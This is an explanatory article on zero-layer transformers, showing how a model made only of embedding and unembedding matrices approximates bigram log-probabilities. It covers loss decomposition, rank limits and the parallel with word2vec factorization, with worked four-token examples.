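# Zero-layer transformers as low-rank approximations of bigram statistics

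## What is a zero-layer transformer, and what does it compute?

A zero-layer transformer is a language model made of only two matrices. The embedding matrix turns the current piece of text into a vector, and the unembedding matrix turns that vector into a score for every piece of text that might come next. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a machine learning model that predicts upcoming words. It does this by giving a probability to each possible next word. Most language models today are transformers, neural networks that stack many layers of computation between the embedding and the unembedding. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers. A zero-layer transformer has none, and one short formula describes its whole computation.

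In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the model under this name in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They wanted to reverse-engineer transformers, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They began with the zero-layer model because it was the simplest available, then went on to models with one and two layers. They spend only a few short paragraphs on the zero-layer case and do not present its mathematics as new. They note that Levy and Goldberg had already observed in 2014 that many early word embeddings amount to a factorization of a log-likelihood table, which means writing a large table as the product of two thinner ones.

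Choi, Wang and Huang (2026) have since studied the same model under the name "state-transition model". Their paper, *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, asks whether ordinary training finds good values for its two matrices. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) look for the parts of full transformers that predict the next token from the current token alone. A zero-layer transformer can make only this kind of prediction, which Chang and Bergen consider arguably the simplest nontrivial kind.

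### Tokens and the bigram table

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Tokens could be single characters or whole words. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, illustrate the choice with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which has 36 characters but only seven words. Single characters make sequences very long, while whole words require a very large vocabulary, and the model can't process a word that is missing from it. Current vocabularies combine common words such as "is", frequent fragments such as "ing", "pre" and "cious", and single characters, so that the tokenizer can spell out anything else. The number of tokens in the vocabulary is written V. For GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, V is 50,257.

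A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone, and the classic way to build one is to count bigrams. Jurafsky and Martin do this, with words as tokens, for 9,332 sentences from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a system that answered questions about restaurants. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times in that corpus, and "want" comes right after it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. Doing this for every pair of words gives the bigram table, whose entry p(j|i) is the probability that token j follows token i. This corpus has a vocabulary of 1,446 words, so its table has about two million entries. A table for GPT-2's vocabulary would have about 2.5 billion.

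A table with four tokens is easier to handle. Suppose a language contains only "the", "a", "cat" and "dog", with these probabilities:

| Current token | next: the | next: a | next: cat | next: dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| cat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Articles are mostly followed by nouns, and nouns by articles. "Cat" is the more likely noun after "the", and "dog" after "a", while the two nouns have identical rows. Every row sums to 1 because its entries are the probabilities of each possible next token. In this table every column also sums to 1, so if each token fills a quarter of the positions in a long text, it also fills a quarter of the positions that come next. All four tokens are therefore equally frequent, and the unigram distribution π, which gives each token's overall frequency,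 is 0.25 for each.

### One token through the model

The embedding matrix W_E has V columns, one per token, and each column is a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. When the current token is i, the model looks up column i, which is the vector e_i. (Textbooks often describe this equivalently as multiplying W_E by a vector that has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere.) The unembedding matrix W_U has V rows of d numbers each, and row j is the vector u_j. To score j as a possible next token, the model takes the dot product u_j·e_i, multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. This raw score is the logit of j after i.

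Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

q(j|i) = exp(u_j·e_i) / Σ_k exp(u_k·e_i)

Here q(j|i) is the model's probability that token j follows token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentials are always positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Adding the same constant to all the logits for one current token doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

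For the four-token language, take a model of width 2 with these hand-picked vectors:

| Token | Embedding e | Unembedding u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the | (0.677, 0.255) | (−1, 0) |
| a | (0.677, −0.255) | (−1, 0) |
| cat | (−0.693, 0) | (1, 1) |
| dog | (−0.693, 0) | (1, −1) |

When the current token is "the", the model looks up (0.677, 0.255) and takes four dot products to get the logits. The logit is −0.677 for both "the" and "a", 0.677 + 0.255 = 0.932 for "cat", and 0.677 − 0.255 = 0.422 for "dog". Exponentiating gives 0.508, 0.508, 2.541 and 1.524, which add up to about 5.08. Dividing by that total gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, which matches the row for "the" in the bigram table. The other three rows match too. The first coordinate separates articles from nouns, and the second records which noun an article favours.

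Doing this for all current tokens at once is a matrix multiplication. The product W_U W_E is a V by V matrix whose entry in row j and column i is u_j·e_i, so it holds every logit that the model can ever produce. (A table printed with one row per current token is this matrix flipped on its diagonal.) Elhage and colleagues write the entire model as

T = W_U W_E

where T stands for the map from the current token to the logits. They add a caution about the word "unembedding", which suggests that W_U undoes what W_E did. If it did, the highest logit after "cat" would belong to "cat", and the model would repeat its input for ever. A useful W_U has to lead from a token to its likely successors.

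The two matrices contain 2Vd numbers in total, as Choi and colleagues count, and all of them are trainable. Many models halve this number by tying the matrices, which means using the same numbers for both. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows this in the smallest GPT-2, where both matrices are 50,257 by 768 and have identical contents. Tying is awkward in a zero-layer model because it turns u_j·e_i into e_j·e_i, so the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" has to equal the logit of "Barack" after "Obama". The plain zero-layer transformer keeps its matrices separate.

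Elhage and colleagues also leave out biases and layer normalization, which ordinary transformers have. Biases are constants that a network adds to its scores whatever the input, for instance to favour common tokens. Omitting them makes little difference, since a model can imitate a bias by reserving one coordinate that equals 1 in every embedding. Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard size before the next step uses it. This complicates the analysis of a deep transformer, but in a zero-layer model it would only replace each e_i with another fixed vector, which one could compute once and store.

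### Why earlier tokens cannot help

In a transformer, attention carries information from one position in the text to another. Phuong and Hutter describe it as what enables the network to use context. A model without layers has no attention, so the tokens before the current one cannot affect the output. Two texts that end in the same token produce the same vector e_i, and therefore the same logits and probabilities. For example, the model makes identical predictions after "the cat" and "a cat".

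Jurafsky and Martin ask which word might follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and suggest "blue", "green" or "clear". A bigram model has to predict the next word from "beautifully" alone, without using "water" or "Pond". The assumption that the next word depends only on the current one is a Markov assumption. Counting models use it for convenience, because long word sequences are too rare to count. A zero-layer transformer is limited to the current token by its architecture, since it has no attention layers to bring in information from earlier tokens.

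Besides attention, each layer of an ordinary transformer normally contains an MLP, a small network that processes every position separately. Adding an MLP without attention would not let the model express anything new, because it would only turn e_i into another vector of width d, which the embedding matrix could have stored directly. Many transformers also add to each embedding a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. A zero-layer model with these vectors could make different predictions early and late in a text, but it still couldn't use the earlier tokens. In the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, position enters only inside the attention layers, so a zero-layer model has no information about position.

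A zero-layer transformer is a bigram model that computes its table from two matrices, whereas a counting model stores the table directly. At best, the transformer matches the true bigram probabilities, in which case its logits equal the logarithms of those probabilities up to an additive constant for each current token.

### The lowest loss the model can reach

"Best" needs a measure. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. If the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" came, the loss at that position is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Had "a" come instead, with its probability of 0.1, the loss would have been 2.30. Confident mistakes are expensive. For a model that uses only the current token, the average over a long text is

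L = −Σ_i π_i Σ_j p(j|i) ln q(j|i)

where p is the true table, q is the model's, and π_i weights each current token by its frequency.

Even a perfect model has some loss, because the next token is partly random. Setting q equal to p in the formula gives the conditional entropy, the lowest loss that any model can reach when it receives only the current token. In the four-token language, a perfect model's average loss is 1.168 after "the" or "a", whose rows contain the same numbers in a different order, and 1.194 after "cat" or "dog". The tokens are equally frequent, so the conditional entropy is the plain average of these four losses, about 1.181.

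The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Logarithms to base 2 would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits, so 1.181 nats are about 1.70 bits. Since e to the power 1.181 is about 3.26, a perfect bigram model has the same average uncertainty as a choice among 3.26 equally likely tokens. If a model also ignored the current token, its best prediction here would be to give all four tokens a probability of 0.25, for a loss of ln 4, or 1.386 nats. Its excess loss, the part above the conditional entropy, is 0.205 nats, which is the most a model can gain from using the current token in this language.

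Choi and colleagues define the optimal loss nearly the same way, but they weight every current token equally, however often it occurs. The two definitions agree for the four-token table but can differ a lot for real text, because a few tokens make up much of any corpus.

### Rank

The hand-picked model above reached the conditional entropy with a width of 2. Whether a given width is enough depends on the rank of the table the model has to reproduce. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) has rank 1, because the second row is three times the first. If the 6 were a 7, the rank would be 2. The four-token model's table of logits has four rows but only rank 2, because "cat" and "dog" have the same row, and the rows for "the" and "a" add up to −1.95 times that row.

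The logits are the product of an embedding matrix and an unembedding matrix with inner dimension d, so their rank is at most d, however large the vocabulary. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains that the log-probabilities can have rank d + 1, because softmax subtracts a separate constant from the logits for each current token. With the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, a zero-layer transformer with separate embedding and unembedding matrices would have about 77 million parameters to represent a table of 2.5 billion entries. Its logits would have rank at most 768, while a table of that size could have rank 50,257.

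## Why does training push its logits towards bigram log-probabilities?

The only properties of the training text that affect a zero-layer transformer's loss are the bigram table and the frequency of each current token. Splitting the loss into two parts shows why its minimum is at the bigram log-probabilities.

### Splitting the loss

In a training text, the same token turns up many times with different successors. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, collects all the positions that share a context into one term of the loss. When the context is a single token, this gives the earlier formula, L = −Σ_i π_i Σ_j p(j|i) ln q(j|i), with p(j|i) counted from the training text. Writing ln q as ln p − ln(p/q) splits the loss in two:

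L = −Σ_i π_i Σ_j p(j|i) ln p(j|i) + Σ_i π_i Σ_j p(j|i) ln [p(j|i) / q(j|i)]

The first part is the conditional entropy, H. It doesn't contain q, so training can't change it. The inner sum of the second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from p(·|i) to q(·|i), where the dot stands for all possible next tokens. It is the average number of extra nats that a model loses by predicting with q when the successors of i actually follow p. The loss is then

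L = H + Σ_i π_i KL(p(·|i) ‖ q(·|i))

and the weighted sum of divergences is the excess loss.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. This follows because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q/p and averaging with weights p gives −KL ≤ Σ_j p (q/p − 1), and the right-hand side is at most 1 − 1 = 0.

In the language of "the", "a", "cat" and "dog", a model that gives every token a probability of 0.25 has a divergence of 0.218 nats after "the" or "a" and 0.193 nats after "cat" or "dog". The average, 0.205 nats, is the most a model can lower its loss in this language by using the current token.

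### The optimal logits

The excess loss is zero when q(j|i) = p(j|i) for every pair. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives ln q(j|i) = u_j·e_i − ln Z_i, where Z_i is the sum of the exponentiated logits for current token i. Setting q equal to p and rearranging,

u_j·e_i = ln p(j|i) + c_i

with c_i = ln Z_i. Softmax ignores such constants, so each c_i can take any value, and the optimal logits form a whole family of tables that all produce the same probabilities.

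The hand-picked model of width 2 for the four-token language belongs to this family. After "the", every logit is about 1.63 above the log of the true probability. For example, the logit for "cat" is 0.932, and its log-probability is −0.693. After "cat", the gap is 1.61 for all four tokens.

This formula makes precise Elhage and colleagues' remark that the best W_U W_E approximates the bigram log-likelihood. It also holds for language models in general, with the whole preceding text in place of the current token. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) states this general version and notes that it is exact only at the unconstrained optimum, where the model can set its logits freely.

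A zero-layer transformer can set its logits freely if its width is at least V − 1. We can choose each c_i so that the logits for current token i sum to zero. The last logit for each current token then follows from the others, so the table has rank at most V − 1, and two matrices of that width can store it. For GPT-2's vocabulary, that width is 50,256. Some tables, such as the one for the four-token language, need a much smaller width.

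### The push on each logit

The optimum shows where training should end up, and the gradient shows how each logit gets there. Write z_ji for the logit of j after i. The part of the loss that involves current token i is

π_i [ln Σ_k exp(z_ki) − Σ_k p(k|i) z_ki]

Differentiating the first term in the brackets with respect to z_ji gives exp(z_ji)/Z_i, which is q(j|i). Differentiating the second gives p(j|i). So

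∂L/∂z_ji = π_i (q(j|i) − p(j|i))

Gradient descent moves each parameter against its gradient, so if every logit were a separate parameter, it would raise the logit of any successor whose predicted probability is too low and lower the logit of any whose predicted probability is too high. For example, if all the logits start at zero in the four-token language, q is 0.25 everywhere. The gradient after "the" is −0.0625 for "cat", −0.0125 for "dog", and 0.0375 for each of the articles. The logit for "cat" rises fastest because its predicted probability is furthest below the true value. The four gradients add up to zero, so descent shifts probability between successors without changing the average logit.

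Training on actual text gives the model one next token at a time, not the distribution p(j|i). When "cat" follows "the", the gradient of the loss is q − 1 on the logit of "cat" and q on the logit of every other token, where q is the probability the model assigns to that token. The logit of "cat" therefore goes up when "cat" comes next and down when another token does. These effects cancel on average when q for "cat" equals the fraction of times that "cat" follows "the", so the model learns frequencies instead of putting all its probability on the most common successor.

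The factor π_i makes the push stronger for common current tokens, which affects the order in which the model learns the pairs. It doesn't change the optimum of a sufficiently wide model, because such a model can bring every divergence to zero whatever the value of π_i.

In reality the logits aren't separate parameters. They come from shared vectors, and the chain rule carries the gradient to those vectors:

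∂L/∂e_i = π_i Σ_j (q(j|i) − p(j|i)) u_j

∂L/∂u_j = Σ_i π_i (q(j|i) − p(j|i)) e_i

According to the first formula, e_i moves towards the average unembedding of the tokens that really follow i, and away from the average unembedding of the tokens that the model predicts. In the second formula, u_j moves in the same way relative to the embeddings of current tokens. Each training position updates the embedding of only one token, but the unembeddings of the entire vocabulary (*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, 2016).

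### Pairs that never occur

If j never follows i in the training text, p(j|i) is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The gradient on that logit is π_i q(j|i), which is always positive because softmax never outputs exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps lowering the logit indefinitely. Thrampoulidis concludes more generally that when some pairs are missing from the text, every model with finite weights has a loss strictly above the conditional entropy.

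Missing pairs are normal. A bigram table for GPT-2's vocabulary has 2.5 billion entries. A text of a billion tokens contains fewer than a billion neighbouring pairs, even if none repeats, so at least 1.5 billion entries are empty.

The cost of a finite logit is small, though. Suppose the model has the right proportions among the successors that do occur, but gives a total probability ε to those that don't. Its divergence for that current token is −ln(1 − ε), or about ε. Lowering the unseen logits by 2.3 relative to the others cuts ε to roughly a tenth, say from 0.01 to 0.001, and saves 0.009 nats. The next 2.3 saves only 0.0009. The push weakens as the logits fall, and a model that stops training after a finite time has large negative logits for these pairs, whose exact values depend on how long it trained. (Giving unseen pairs a probability of zero may also be a bad idea for predicting new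 text, which is why counting models smooth their tables.)

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, study the whole table in this situation. They let both matrices vary, as in a zero-layer transformer, and add a penalty on large weights, then shrink the penalty towards zero. They prove that when the width is at least V, the logits split into two parts. One part stays finite and makes the logits of any two observed successors of the same token differ by the logarithm of their probability ratio. The other part grows without limit and depends only on which pairs occur in the text, not how often.

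In a hypothetical language, articles never follow articles and nouns never follow nouns. "The" is followed by "cat" with probability 0.6 and by "dog" with probability 0.4, and these probabilities are swapped for "a". After "the", the logit of "cat" should settle at ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 above that of "dog", while the gap between the logits of nouns and articles keeps growing. Since "the" and "a" have the same set of possible successors, the growing part is the same for both, and Zhao and colleagues' result implies that their embeddings eventually point in nearly the same direction. The small difference that separates "cat" from "dog" remains, but it makes up a shrinking share of each vector.

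Zhao and colleagues use the shrinking penalty as a stand-in for long training by gradient descent. They call this a heuristic because nobody has proved the two equivalent for this kind of problem. They also trained a four-layer transformer with a width of 128 and a vocabulary of 104 tokens until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum, and found a similar pattern. Zero-layer models of practical size have a width far below V, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

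### Many matrices for one table

The table of logits does not uniquely determine the matrices W_E and W_U. For any invertible d by d matrix M, replacing W_E with M W_E and W_U with W_U M⁻¹ leaves every logit unchanged, because the M's cancel in the product. A single coordinate of an embedding therefore has no meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues make the related point that one can rotate a transformer's internal vectors without changing its behaviour, provided one also rotates all the matrices that interact with them.

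Angles between embeddings can also change without affecting the predictions. In the hand-picked model, the embeddings of "the" and "a" are (0.677, 0.255) and (0.677, −0.255), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.75. Multiplying the second coordinate of every embedding by ten and dividing the second coordinate of every unembedding by ten leaves the predictions unchanged, but the cosine becomes −0.87, so the two embeddings go from similar to nearly opposite. The bigram table doesn't favour one version over another, though penalties on large weights or the starting point of training may do so.

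Adding the same vector v to every unembedding also leaves the predictions unchanged, because it adds v·e_i to all the logits for current token i, which only changes c_i. Apart from this shift, changes of basis are often the only freedom. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, give the condition for this, which earlier work had established. The embeddings must span all d dimensions, and so must the differences between unembeddings. If two models of equal width meet this condition and make identical predictions, they differ only by an invertible linear map, when unembeddings are compared by their differences. The four-token model meets the condition. Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models that don't meet it, where the map links only the parts of the vectors that affect the dot products. The remaining parts are arbitrary. For instance, if a coordinate is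 zero in every unembedding, the embeddings can have any values there.

A change of basis preserves some geometric properties. Two tokens with the same embedding, like "cat" and "dog" in the example, still share an embedding afterwards, and parallel differences between embeddings stay parallel. Interpretations of a zero-layer model's vectors are more reliable when based on properties like these, or on the product W_U W_E, than when based on distances and cosines.

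### Successors instead of copies

Training does not push W_U towards the inverse of W_E, even in a model wide enough to allow it. If W_U were the inverse, W_U W_E would be the identity matrix, which has rank V and so requires a width of at least V. Its ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere would make every token its own most likely successor, but most words rarely follow themselves. The diagonal entry for token i should be ln p(i|i) + c_i. In the hand-picked model, the logit of "the" after "the" is −0.677, tied for the lowest of the four.

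Full transformers show a similar separation. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compares each token's embedding with its own unembedding in several models that keep the two matrices separate, and finds the pairs largely orthogonal, meaning that their dot products are close to zero relative to the vectors' lengths. Those models have many layers between the two matrices, so the comparison shows only that their unembeddings don't simply recover the input token, not that the product of the matrices holds bigram probabilities.

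When the embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, the logit for a token following itself equals the squared length of its embedding, so it can't be negative. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* repeats an argument by Goldberg and Levy that a token with almost no chance of following itself would need an embedding of almost zero length, which could encode little else about the token. Deep models can avoid this problem because their layers transform the vector between the embedding and the unembedding. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that in those models, the shared matrix is shaped more by its output role than by its input role.

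### Frequency and association

A bigram log-probability mixes two kinds of information. "The" has a high probability after many tokens simply because it is common, while "Obama" has a high probability after "Barack" because the two words belong together. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, isolates the second kind. It compares how often two tokens occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

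PMI(i, j) = ln [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] = ln [p(j|i) / p(j)]

Here p(i, j) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of neighbours is i followed by j. Rearranging gives

ln p(j|i) = ln p(j) + PMI(i, j)

PMI is positive if i makes j more likely, negative if it makes j less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. In the four-token language, where every p(j) is 0.25, "cat" after "the" has a PMI of ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.69, "dog" after "the" has 0.18, and "the" after "the" has −0.92. Averaged over all the pairs in a text, PMI equals the excess loss of a model that always predicts the unigram distribution, which here is again 0.205 nats.

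A zero-layer transformer can store the two terms separately. The first term, ln p(j), doesn't depend on the current token, so it needs only one coordinate, which is 1 in every embedding and ln p(j) in the unembedding of token j. The remaining d − 1 coordinates can represent the PMI table.

Associations also seem harder to recover from inside larger models. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal vectors, on two Pythia models. In the larger one, which has about a billion parameters, the best probe explained 89% of the variance in unigram log-probability and 82% in bigram log-probability, but only 63% in bigram PMI. A probe can score well on bigram log-probability partly by picking up how common a token is. These probes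 estimated how likely a token was given the one before it, after the model had read both, so the results are weak evidence about the logits that the model computes for the next token.

### Levy and Goldberg's factorization

The mathematics of the zero-layer transformer is closely related to older research on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words for use in other language tasks. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a popular program for learning these vectors. One of its methods, skip-gram with negative sampling, worked well, but it wasn't clear what quantity its vectors encoded until Levy and Goldberg identified it in 2014 in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*.

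Skip-gram gives each word two vectors, one for its role as a word w and one for its role as a neighbouring context word c. For each real pair (w, c) from the text, it draws k random context words according to their overall frequency and pairs them with w. Training adjusts the vectors so that the dot product x = w·c is high for real pairs and low for random ones. The estimated probability that a pair is real is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

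Suppose that the width is large enough for each dot product to take its best value independently. A pair (w, c) appears in the real data in proportion to p(w, c), and among the random pairs in proportion to k p(w) p(c). The best σ(x) is the fraction of these appearances that are real, so e^x must equal the ratio of real to random ones. Taking logarithms,

w·c = PMI(w, c) − ln k

Skip-gram thus factorizes a table of PMI values, shifted by a constant, without ever constructing it. This is the parallel that Elhage and colleagues cite, but a zero-layer transformer differs from skip-gram in its training objective and in what counts as a pair:

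| | Zero-layer transformer | Skip-gram with negative sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training task | Give a probability to every possible next token | Tell real pairs from random ones |
| Pairs | A token and the one right after it | A word and each neighbour within a window on both sides |
| Optimal dot product | ln p(j\|i) + c_i | PMI(w, c) − ln k |
| Free constants | One per current token | None |

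The random context words remove the frequency term. According to the formula in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), the optimum divides the conditional probability by the distribution these words are drawn from. Drawing them by overall frequency gives PMI, while drawing them uniformly would give the conditional log-probability plus a constant. The sigmoid also applies to each pair separately, so adding a constant to all of a word's dot products changes the predictions, whereas a softmax would cancel it.

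Skip-gram's window discards word order. In the four-token language, "cat" after "the" has a PMI of 0.69, and "the" after "cat" has a PMI of 0.47. With a window of one word on each side, skip-gram would pool the two cases and assign both a PMI of 0.59. This does little harm for finding related words, but next-token prediction depends on which word comes first.

Levy and Goldberg also analysed noise-contrastive estimation, which is closer to the zero-layer transformer. It too trains on real and random samples, but its optimal dot product is ln p(w|c) − ln k. If c is the current token and w the next one, these are optimal logits for a zero-layer transformer, with every c_i equal to −ln k. Word2vec's other method predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. Zhao and colleagues note that if the only neighbour is the preceding word and the model uses a full softmax, this method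 has the same training loss as a zero-layer transformer. In practice, word2vec avoided the full softmax because summing over the whole vocabulary took too much computation at the time.

Pairs that never occur are also a problem for skip-gram, since their PMI is minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg derive the optimum by setting a derivative to zero, but Zhao and colleagues note that no finite dot product makes the derivative zero for these pairs.

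The assumption of sufficient width is just as important. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With one random word per real pair, the objective was 31.4% away from its optimal value at a width of 100, 29.4% at 500 and 7.4% at 1,000. When the vectors are too narrow to reproduce every entry in the table, the objective penalizes errors on rare pairs less than errors on frequent ones, so the model approximates the rare pairs less accurately.

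## What does a width smaller than the vocabulary do to the table?

A model whose width d is smaller than its vocabulary can produce only some of the possible bigram tables, because its logits have rank at most d and its log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1. *Sigsoftmax* (Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2018) traces this limit to the exponential inside softmax, which the logarithm undoes. It proposes multiplying the exponential by a sigmoid, which removes the limit because the logarithm of that product is not linear in the logits.

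### When an exact fit is possible

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai et al., 2017) makes the rank limit precise. Let A be the true table of log-probabilities, with one row per context and no probability equal to zero. The logit tables that fit the data perfectly are A and every table that differs from it by a constant in each row. A model of width d can match every probability if and only if d is at least the smallest rank among these tables. The paper also shows that their ranks differ by at most one, so a model with d < rank(A) − 1 gives wrong probabilities for at least one context, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

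Their contexts were whole preceding texts, so they had to assume a network powerful enough to turn each text into any required vector. This assumption is unnecessary for a zero-layer transformer, because its contexts are single tokens and the embedding matrix can hold any vector for each one.

Subtracting each row's average from its entries gives the family member with the smallest rank, because every member yields the same centred table and centring never raises the rank. Choi and colleagues use this version of the condition, in which a zero-layer model with separate matrices can represent a bigram table exactly when its width is at least the rank of the centred log-probability table.

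For the language of "the", "a", "cat" and "dog", the log-probability table has rank 3. Centring it gives the logits of the hand-picked model, which have rank 2, so a model needs a width of at least 2 to fit the bigram probabilities exactly, and width 2 is enough.

GPT-2's vocabulary is far larger than its width of 768. A zero-layer model with that vocabulary and width has 77 million parameters for the table's 2.53 billion cells, or one for every 33. A table without any special structure would have a centred rank about 65 times the width.

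Yang and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck hurts real models. They replaced the softmax of a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, with a weighted average of 15 softmaxes, whose logarithm can have any rank. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) fell from 57.3 to 54.4, a drop in loss of about 0.05 nats, even though the new model had slightly fewer parameters. They then tried models that predict single characters, where the rank limit can't constrain the model because the vocabulary has only a few dozen entries and the width is in the hundreds. The best mixture scored 1.49 bits per character on the test text, the same as plain softmax. The two results suggest that the rank limit caused at least part of the loss on words, although a table of whole contexts is much larger than a bigram table.

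### What the limit leaves free

The limit applies to log-probabilities. The table of probabilities usually has full rank, even when the model is as narrow as possible. Take a width-1 model of three tokens with embeddings 0, ln 2 and ln 3 and unembeddings 0, 1 and 2. Its exponentiated logits are:

| Current token | next: first | next: second | next: third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
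| second | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| third | 1 | 3 | 9 |

No row is a linear combination of the other two, so the rank is 3. Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities without changing the rank. For any vocabulary, a width-1 model has a full-rank probability table whenever its embeddings all differ and its unembeddings all differ. A full-rank table of bigram probabilities is therefore no evidence that a model needs a large width, and one has to look at the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

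*Lost in Backpropagation* points out that even a width of 2 is enough for a model to rank the most likely next token first and match its probability as closely as one likes. One way is to space all V unembeddings evenly around a circle and point each embedding at the unembedding of its most likely successor, which then has the largest dot product. Lengthening the embedding from zero raises the successor's probability from 1/V towards 1, so some length gives the right value.

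This would be a poor language model, because the second most likely tokens would always be the successor's neighbours on the circle, whatever the text contained. It is also impractical for a large vocabulary. With 50,257 points on a circle of radius 1, the cosine of the angle between neighbours is within 0.000000008 of 1, so putting the right token one nat ahead of its neighbours would take an embedding about 128 million units long. Still, the construction shows that a narrow model can get any one feature of each row right, such as the top token, but can't set all the log-probability ratios in all the rows independently.

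The circle also shows why Yang and colleagues had to exclude zero probabilities. If every token had exactly one possible successor and no two tokens shared a successor, the probability table would have rank V, but a width-2 model could still come arbitrarily close to it by lengthening its embeddings. Real bigram tables are mostly zeros, so the exact-fit condition is less reliable for them than for tables in which every pair occurs.

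### The four-token language at width 1

Width 1 is one coordinate too narrow for the four-token language, in which "cat" should have a higher logit than "dog" after "the" and a lower one after "a". At this width, each embedding e and unembedding u is a single number, and the gap between the two nouns' logits is e_the × (u_cat − u_dog) after "the" and e_a × (u_cat − u_dog) after "a". These gaps can have opposite signs only if e_the and e_a do, but then all the logits after "a" would be in the reverse order of those after "the". If the model ranked both nouns above both articles after "the", it would rank both articles above both nouns after "a".

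The best width-1 model captures only the larger pattern, because fitting that one lowers the loss more. Its embedding is 0.693 for both articles and −0.693 for both nouns, and its unembedding is −1 for the articles and 1 for the nouns. After "the", the logits are −0.693, −0.693, 0.693 and 0.693. Exponentiating gives 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2, and dividing by their sum, 5, gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The table below lists each set of four probabilities in the order "the", "a", "cat", "dog".

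| Model | After "the" | After "a" | After "cat" or "dog" | Average excess loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform guess | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.205 |
| Width 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.013 |
| Width 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |

The width-1 model still predicts nouns after articles and articles after nouns, in exactly the right proportions, but it gives "the" and "a" the same row, the average of their true rows. The excess loss after "the" is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.025 nats, and it is the same after "a". The rows for "cat" and "dog" add none, so the average over the four tokens is about 0.013 nats. One coordinate thus removes 94% of the excess loss of a uniform guess, a fraction that Choi and colleagues call the relative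 prediction gain.

In this language all tokens are equally common. In real text, a single coordinate has another use, which is to record how common each token is. Ziming Liu, in *Unigram toy model is surprisingly rich* (2026), calculates the resulting loss for 50,304 tokens whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, which holds approximately in real language and makes the frequency of the r-th most common token proportional to 1/r. The loss would be 7.57 nats, compared with 10.83 for a uniform guess, even though a model that narrow would have learned nothing about which tokens go together.

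### Why the best fit is not a truncated singular value decomposition

There is a standard recipe for approximating a large table by one of low rank. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 patterns:

A = σ_1 a_1 b_1ᵀ + σ_2 a_2 b_2ᵀ + …

Each a_k is a list with one number per row, and each b_k is a list with one number per column. The squares of the numbers in each list sum to 1, the a's are at right angles to one another, and so are the b's. The singular value σ_k measures the strength of the kth pattern, and the patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest. Truncating the SVD keeps only the first d patterns. The squared errors of the resulting matrix sum to σ_{d+1}² + σ_{d+2}² + …, and by the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank d or less has a smaller sum.

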